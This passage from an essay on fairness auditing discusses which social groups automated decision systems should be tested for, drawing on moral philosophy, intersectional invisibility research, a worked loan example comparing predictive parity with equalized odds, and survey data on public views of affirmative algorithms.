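The auditor has to define the groups in advance, because even among the 1,000 random groups the largest gap would probably be about 6 points. Anyone who finds a badly treated group by searching should check whether the gap also appears in new patients.

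The fourth step matters because people who favor auditing socially meaningful groups care most about disadvantages that recur across systems. The type of scanner used might cause as large a gap as migration status in one system and no gap in the next. The auditor would also have to check whether the two factors overlap, since a hospital that mostly treats migrants may have an old scanner.

No one seems to have done this audit for decisions about people. Soffer and colleagues made a similar comparison, but only for how agents respond to one another. The breast screening evaluation compared social and medical groups in one system. The system did worse on the medical groups, but a feature that makes a cancer hard to see is much more likely to affect its performance than the hour of an appointment.

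A version for language models would be easy to run. Prama and colleagues had already replaced the identities in their prompts with meaningless strings such as "abc" to trace the connections behind the bias. Someone could ask models to write about the 165 real identities and several hundred invented ones, then compare how negative the results are. This would show whether models write more negatively about groups with a history than about groups without one, though it would measure only what they write.

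## Whether facts about categorisation can show who deserves protection

An audit of that kind could show whether automated systems treat migrants worse than arbitrary groups. It could not show that a bank owes migrants any special protection. Someone who wanted to draw that conclusion from the psychology might argue as follows:

1. People in this society use category G when they decide how to treat one another.
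2. Therefore, fairness criteria should protect G.

The fact that people sort others into groups and treat those groups differently does not show that a fairness criterion ought to protect them. The philosopher David Hume warned in the eighteenth century against moving from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. People also sort plumbers into good and bad ones and treat them very differently, but that is not a reason for a fairness criterion to protect bad plumbers.

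### Three ways to supply the missing premise

The argument needs a moral premise, and writers on discrimination have offered at least three.

- Harm: decision-makers should not add to serious disadvantages that build up. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that if only one employer preferred men, a rejected woman could easily find work elsewhere. For Hinsch, the specific wrong of discrimination arises when she meets the same rejection nearly everywhere.
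- Hierarchy: decision-makers should not help to keep some groups below others. Lucas, in *Identity as Proxy*, argues that American courts are suspicious of racial distinctions because race has served to shut people out of politics and public benefits. The category itself only stands in for that history.
- Disrespect: decision-makers should not treat anyone as worth less than other people. An employer can break this rule with a single rejection, even if the applicant finds a better job the next day.

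Each premise requires further facts. Memory-error experiments show that people sort strangers by race, but someone who relies on the harm premise must also show that this sorting deprives people of jobs, homes or something else that matters.

Proof that a group is treated unequally does not show whether it deserves protection. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, uses a definition of discrimination that covers any group and does not assume that discrimination is wrong. One of Thomsen's examples is an employer who refuses to hire anyone below average height. This employer indirectly disadvantages women and, by Thomsen's definition, directly discriminates against short people of both sexes, but that leaves open whether short people deserve protection.

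### If almost any label will do

The boys in Tajfel's experiments favoured strangers who supposedly shared their taste in paintings. If such favouritism were enough to justify protecting a group, auditors would have to protect people who like Klee's paintings and almost any other group an experimenter could invent.

Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, offers a way to exclude such groups. In Lyon's view, a group matters for social justice when membership helps cause its members' disadvantages and people could change this by acting together. Suppose people whose surnames begin with N to Z were much poorer than everyone else by coincidence. Their poverty would be bad, but nobody would campaign for justice for N-to-Z surnames, because the surname does not explain why anyone is poor.

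Causation alone would not exclude Tajfel's groups, since a boy's label did cause others to give him less money. The important difference is how long the effect lasts. Lyon is concerned with relations between groups, where laws, customs and the distribution of wealth sustain those relations over long periods. Such relations shape the choices open to people who join the group later. Nothing outside the laboratory sustained the Klee group in this way.

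### Advantaged groups are just as easy to recognise

People recognise men as readily as women. The "who said what" experiments cannot show which sex needs protection, because confusing two men with each other counts the same as confusing two women in the score for sorting by sex.

The same symmetry has had large effects in American constitutional law. Courts apply strict review to government decisions based on race, whichever race they disadvantage, so white plaintiffs have been able to challenge programmes meant to help minorities. Lucas wants courts to ask instead whether a decision worsens a history of discrimination or keeps people out of politics. Under this test, a judge reviewing a voter identification law would ask whether it stops people from voting, and would not need proof of a racial motive. A pregnant government employee who lost her job would not have to show that her employer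 dismissed her for being a woman. Since Lucas wrote in 2015, the Supreme Court has moved the other way, ruling in 2023 against Harvard's use of race in admissions.

How serious this objection is depends on the moral premise. Someone who objects to hierarchy can protect women without giving men the same protection, because men and women differ in social rank. But if the objection is to disrespect, both need protection, because an employer who despises men also treats them as worth less than others.

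### People who fit no typical image

Some people suffer because others do not readily place them in a category. *Not heard or remembered* (Sesko, Sternberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory that Valerie Purdie-Vaughns and Richard Eibach proposed in 2008. According to the theory, people tend to picture a white woman when they think of a typical woman, and a man when they think of a typical Black person. Black women fit neither image well, so others may overlook them, which Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach called intersectional invisibility.

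Later studies support the idea. *Capturing experienced invisibility among people with multiple stigmatized identities* summarises experiments in which white participants made more mistakes recognising the faces and remembering the statements of Black women than those of white women or of men of either race. In *On intersectionality*, participants rated Black women in various social roles no differently from people in those roles whose race and sex were not specified.

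The pattern also appears in text. Northwestern University's *Kellogg study suggests that some intersectional groups are more represented than others* (2024) reports that in everyday English, about 59% of the traits studied are associated with white men and about 5% with Black women. Tessa Charlesworth, one of the researchers, expects language models to be particularly inaccurate about groups that are nearly absent from their data.

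*A 120-year timeline of literature reveals distinctive patterns of “invisibility”* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Asian men, as well as Black women, have appeared relatively rarely in English-language books. The theory that each additional stigmatised identity makes a person less visible does not explain why books mention Asian men less than Asian women, since men are the advantaged sex. A mismatch between stereotypes might explain it, if people tend to associate being Asian with femininity and being Black with masculinity. *Intersectional invisibility*, by Sternberg, Badea and colleagues, reports more direct evidence for mismatch from three experiments with 397 participants. People made more memory errors about statements by North African gay men if they personally thought that being gay and being North African did not go together.

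Sesko and colleagues studied how often people feel overlooked. For ten evenings, 301 students at two American universities reported whether any of five things had happened that day, such as someone ignoring them or attributing their words to another person. Students reported at least one incident on 27% of days. The researchers also counted how many of seven stigmatised identities each student had, including being a woman, not being white and being the first in the family to go to college. The expected number of incidents was 18% higher for each additional identity, so it would be almost twice as high for a student with four as for a student with none (1.18⁴ = 1.94). The count gives every identity equal weight, so it cannot show whether particular combinations matter.

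Being overlooked might sometimes help. In a 2012 study, participants thought less of white women leaders who behaved dominantly, but not of Black women who did the same. This evidence is weak. FORRT's *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?* lists one replication attempt, which failed, and *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* notes that related research has reached conflicting conclusions.

If groups deserved protection in proportion to how readily people use them as categories, Black women would deserve less than Black men or white women, which is a strong reason to reject the idea. The harm premise avoids this result, because people who go unheard at work or unrecognised by a teacher can lose a lot. But an auditor who checks only the most familiar categories may still miss them. *Intersectional Invisibility in Women's Diversity Interventions* warns that programmes for "women" can leave out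 women from racial minorities for the same reason. An auditor should therefore check combinations of important categories, even when few people use those combinations as categories.

### Whether naming a group strengthens it

To include a group in a fairness criterion, someone has to define the group and usually ask people whether they belong to it. This may make the category matter more to people. In the T-shirt experiments, teachers made shirt colours important to children just by using the colours, even when they treated both groups equally.

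Lucas describes similar problems for adults. To claim legal protection, people may have to present themselves as members of a category that fits them badly, which can cause psychological harm. Courts may also treat race as a natural fact about a person, although the law helped to create racial categories.

The comparison with classrooms is imperfect because the teachers used the colours in front of the children whose attitudes the researchers measured, whereas an auditor can calculate approval rates without telling loan officers which group any applicant belongs to. The risk is greater if newspapers report the results, or if staff see each applicant's group on the screen. Leaving a group out of the criterion also doesn't stop landlords and employers from using the category.

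Lucas's alternative would also require naming groups. A court would still ask whether a decision worsens discrimination against a particular group, but the plaintiff would define that group.

The objection is stronger for categories that hardly anyone uses. If people already treat migrants badly, an audit may do enough good to justify drawing extra attention to migration. Regular reports on left-handed borrowers would have less bad treatment to correct, and might lead people to start noticing who is left-handed.

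### If only persons matter

Hinsch imagines a well-qualified woman whom employers hesitate to hire because women leave leadership jobs early more often than men. She tells them not to judge her by her group. Behind her complaint is an idea many philosophers share, that only individual persons ultimately matter morally. If they are right, it is not obvious why an auditor should compare groups. Employers hire individuals, and Hinsch finds it puzzling to say that a group has been treated unfairly when none of its members has.

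Lyon agrees that individuals are the ultimate reason why anything matters, but does not think every moral judgement has to be about particular individuals. A change in how a society treats women will affect girls who are not yet born. Nobody can list these girls, so we can only take their interests into account by thinking about women as a group. An evaluation that measured only a policy's effects on today's individuals would miss its effects on them.

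Asylum seekers in Britain show how such a group can form. They arrive with little in common, but immigration law, newspapers and the rules about work put them in the same position, and some now use "asylum seeker" as a political identity. People who will seek asylum in five years have an interest in what happens to the group now.

Members of a group can share one disadvantage and differ in other ways. Lyon mentions a black Wall Street banker who cannot get a taxi to stop. His income means he shouldn't be described as poor, but it doesn't make the taxi drivers' behaviour a purely individual matter.

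Auditors also need groups for a statistical reason. A bank's single decision to approve or refuse a woman does not show how likely the bank was to make a mistake about her. An auditor can estimate that risk only by looking at many people who are like her in some respect, so even someone who cares only about individuals has to compare groups.

### Hinsch's test of equal predictive values

Hinsch's own test compares groups in this way. A procedure is fair, on this account, if its predictions are equally reliable in every demographic group. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whom its system expects to default:

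| | Recent migrants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 40 | 20 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 30 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| Approved | 60 | 80 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 54 (90%) | 72 (90%) |
| Refused among all who would repay | 10 of 64 (16%) | 5 of 77 (6%) |

The bank passes Hinsch's test because 75% of its refusals and 90% of its approvals are correct in both groups. It fails equalized odds because it refuses 16% of the migrants who would repay but only 6% of the other applicants who would repay.

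Computer scientists generally treat these as two reasonable standards that usually conflict. Hinsch thinks only the reliability of predictions measures procedural fairness. The 16% figure describes people who would repay, and a bank that already knew who they were would not need a prediction. A sound estimate should use all the available evidence, including the system's decision. When the system refuses an applicant, the chance of a mistake is 25% in both groups. Hinsch treats airport security as a special case, because a passenger knows that he is not carrying a bomb and the staff do not. Even there, Hinsch denies that the staff must always act on what only the passenger knows. With loans, neither the bank nor the applicant can be sure about repayment.

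This explains well what a bank should consider when deciding, but it is less convincing as an instruction to auditors, who review the results afterwards. Creditworthy migrants were refused loans at more than twice the rate of other creditworthy applicants, whatever the bank knew at the time.

Hinsch treats such gaps as questions of distributive justice and adds two further requirements. The burdens on individuals, including the worst off, must be proportionate to what the system achieves. For example, a low credit score based on frequent house moves may do much more damage to a poor tenant than to a well-paid professional. The results must also fit a just distribution across society, so a fair promotion procedure can still be objectionable if it leaves few women in senior management. Hinsch leaves the limit on individual burdens to common sense and a fair political process.

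Under this framework, the list of protected attributes is no longer central. Hinsch thinks it is circular to explain discrimination as the wrongful treatment of groups that suffer discrimination. Scoring systems can also disadvantage very specific groups that nobody had recognised or mistreated before. But someone still has to decide which groups the predictions should be equally reliable for. Checking a very large collection of groups, as multicalibration does, would fit Hinsch's aim best.

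### What the public thinks

If a fair political process is to settle part of the question, it matters what people consider fair. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people in the United States to judge an algorithm that helped companies choose whom to interview or helped courts decide whom to release on bail.

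Each participant read about one of four algorithms. The "affirmative" one gave priority to members of historically marginalised groups over similar people, and the "discriminatory" one gave priority to historically favoured groups. The "fair" one was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group. The fourth description did not mention groups. The researchers did not name any specific group or use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory" in the descriptions. Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how much they trusted and supported it.

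| | Hiring (598 people) | Bail (595 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rated of the three that mention groups | Fair | Fair |
| Affirmative compared with discriminatory | Affirmative rated higher | Rated about the same |
| Political differences over the affirmative algorithm | Liberals trusted and supported it more | No significant difference |
| Racial differences over the affirmative algorithm | No significant difference | White participants rated it lower than others did |

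The type of algorithm accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail. Some participants first read that the hiring or bail system had long been unjust to certain groups, but this made no significant difference to their ratings.

Lima and colleagues also asked which groups participants considered historically marginalised. About 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. No other kind of group reached 10%. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to mention race, sex and LGBTQ+ people in both studies. Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about affirmative algorithms partly because they disagree about who is marginalised. That is plausible, but political outlook could also explain both disagreements. The sample leaned liberal, and participants might have answered differently if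 they had read about real groups.

Evidence like this can help a legislature predict which rules people will accept and which it will need to explain. It also gives some support to the widely shared principle that similar people should have similar chances. But it cannot show who suffers harm. Disability was not among the four kinds of group that participants mentioned most, but that is no reason to stop protecting disabled people. Majorities can also be badly wrong. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people.

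### Six cases

The table applies the four views to six attributes. Each entry answers whether a fairness criterion should compare groups defined by that attribute.

| Attribute | Social meaning | Every computable group | Legal lists | Social relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes, also in combinations | Yes | Yes, but also study how people rank and separate races |
| Caste | Yes, where it shapes daily life | Yes, if the data record it | Yes in India, rarely by name elsewhere | Yes, as with race |
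| Body weight | Probably | Yes, if someone includes it | Only in a few places | Perhaps: much stigma, but little segregation |
| Left-handedness | No | Yes, if someone includes it | No | No |
| Birth on a Tuesday | No | Yes, if someone includes it | No | No |
| Scrolling slowly | No | Yes, if someone includes it | Only if it tracks a listed ground | Not at present |

All four views support comparing races and, in India, castes. But an auditor elsewhere who follows a legal list may overlook caste, even where many people still treat one another according to it.

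People are stereotyped by body weight, but most legislatures have not made it a protected characteristic. *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022) traces stereotypes of 14 groups, including fat and thin people, through English-language books. Someone who defends leaving weight out of the law could argue that it is sometimes relevant to a job, or that only legislators should add a protected characteristic. Evidence of prejudice alone would not refute either argument.

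Only advocates of checking every computable group would make the comparison for left-handedness and Tuesday births, and only if someone had chosen the attribute. They have a point, because a large and lasting gap for people born on a Tuesday would probably reveal a programming error that the bank ought to correct. But the bank could correct it without treating people born on a Tuesday as a protected group. The answer could also vary by place. For example, the Akan of Ghana traditionally give children a name for the weekday of their birth and associate different days with different characters.

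The views disagree most about slow scrollers. Wachter's argument about artificial immutability supports protecting them, although no law lists them and nobody thinks of them as a group. Suppose software used by many employers rejects a slow scroller and a Dalit (a member of the castes at the bottom of India's hierarchy) equally often, and both end up without work. If harm is what matters, their claims are equally strong as long as they lose the same amount. Someone who cares about hierarchy will give the Dalit priority, because each rejection of a Dalit also helps keep a whole caste at the bottom. Someone who objects only to disrespect may find nothing wrong in the slow scroller's case, since nobody thought any less of her.
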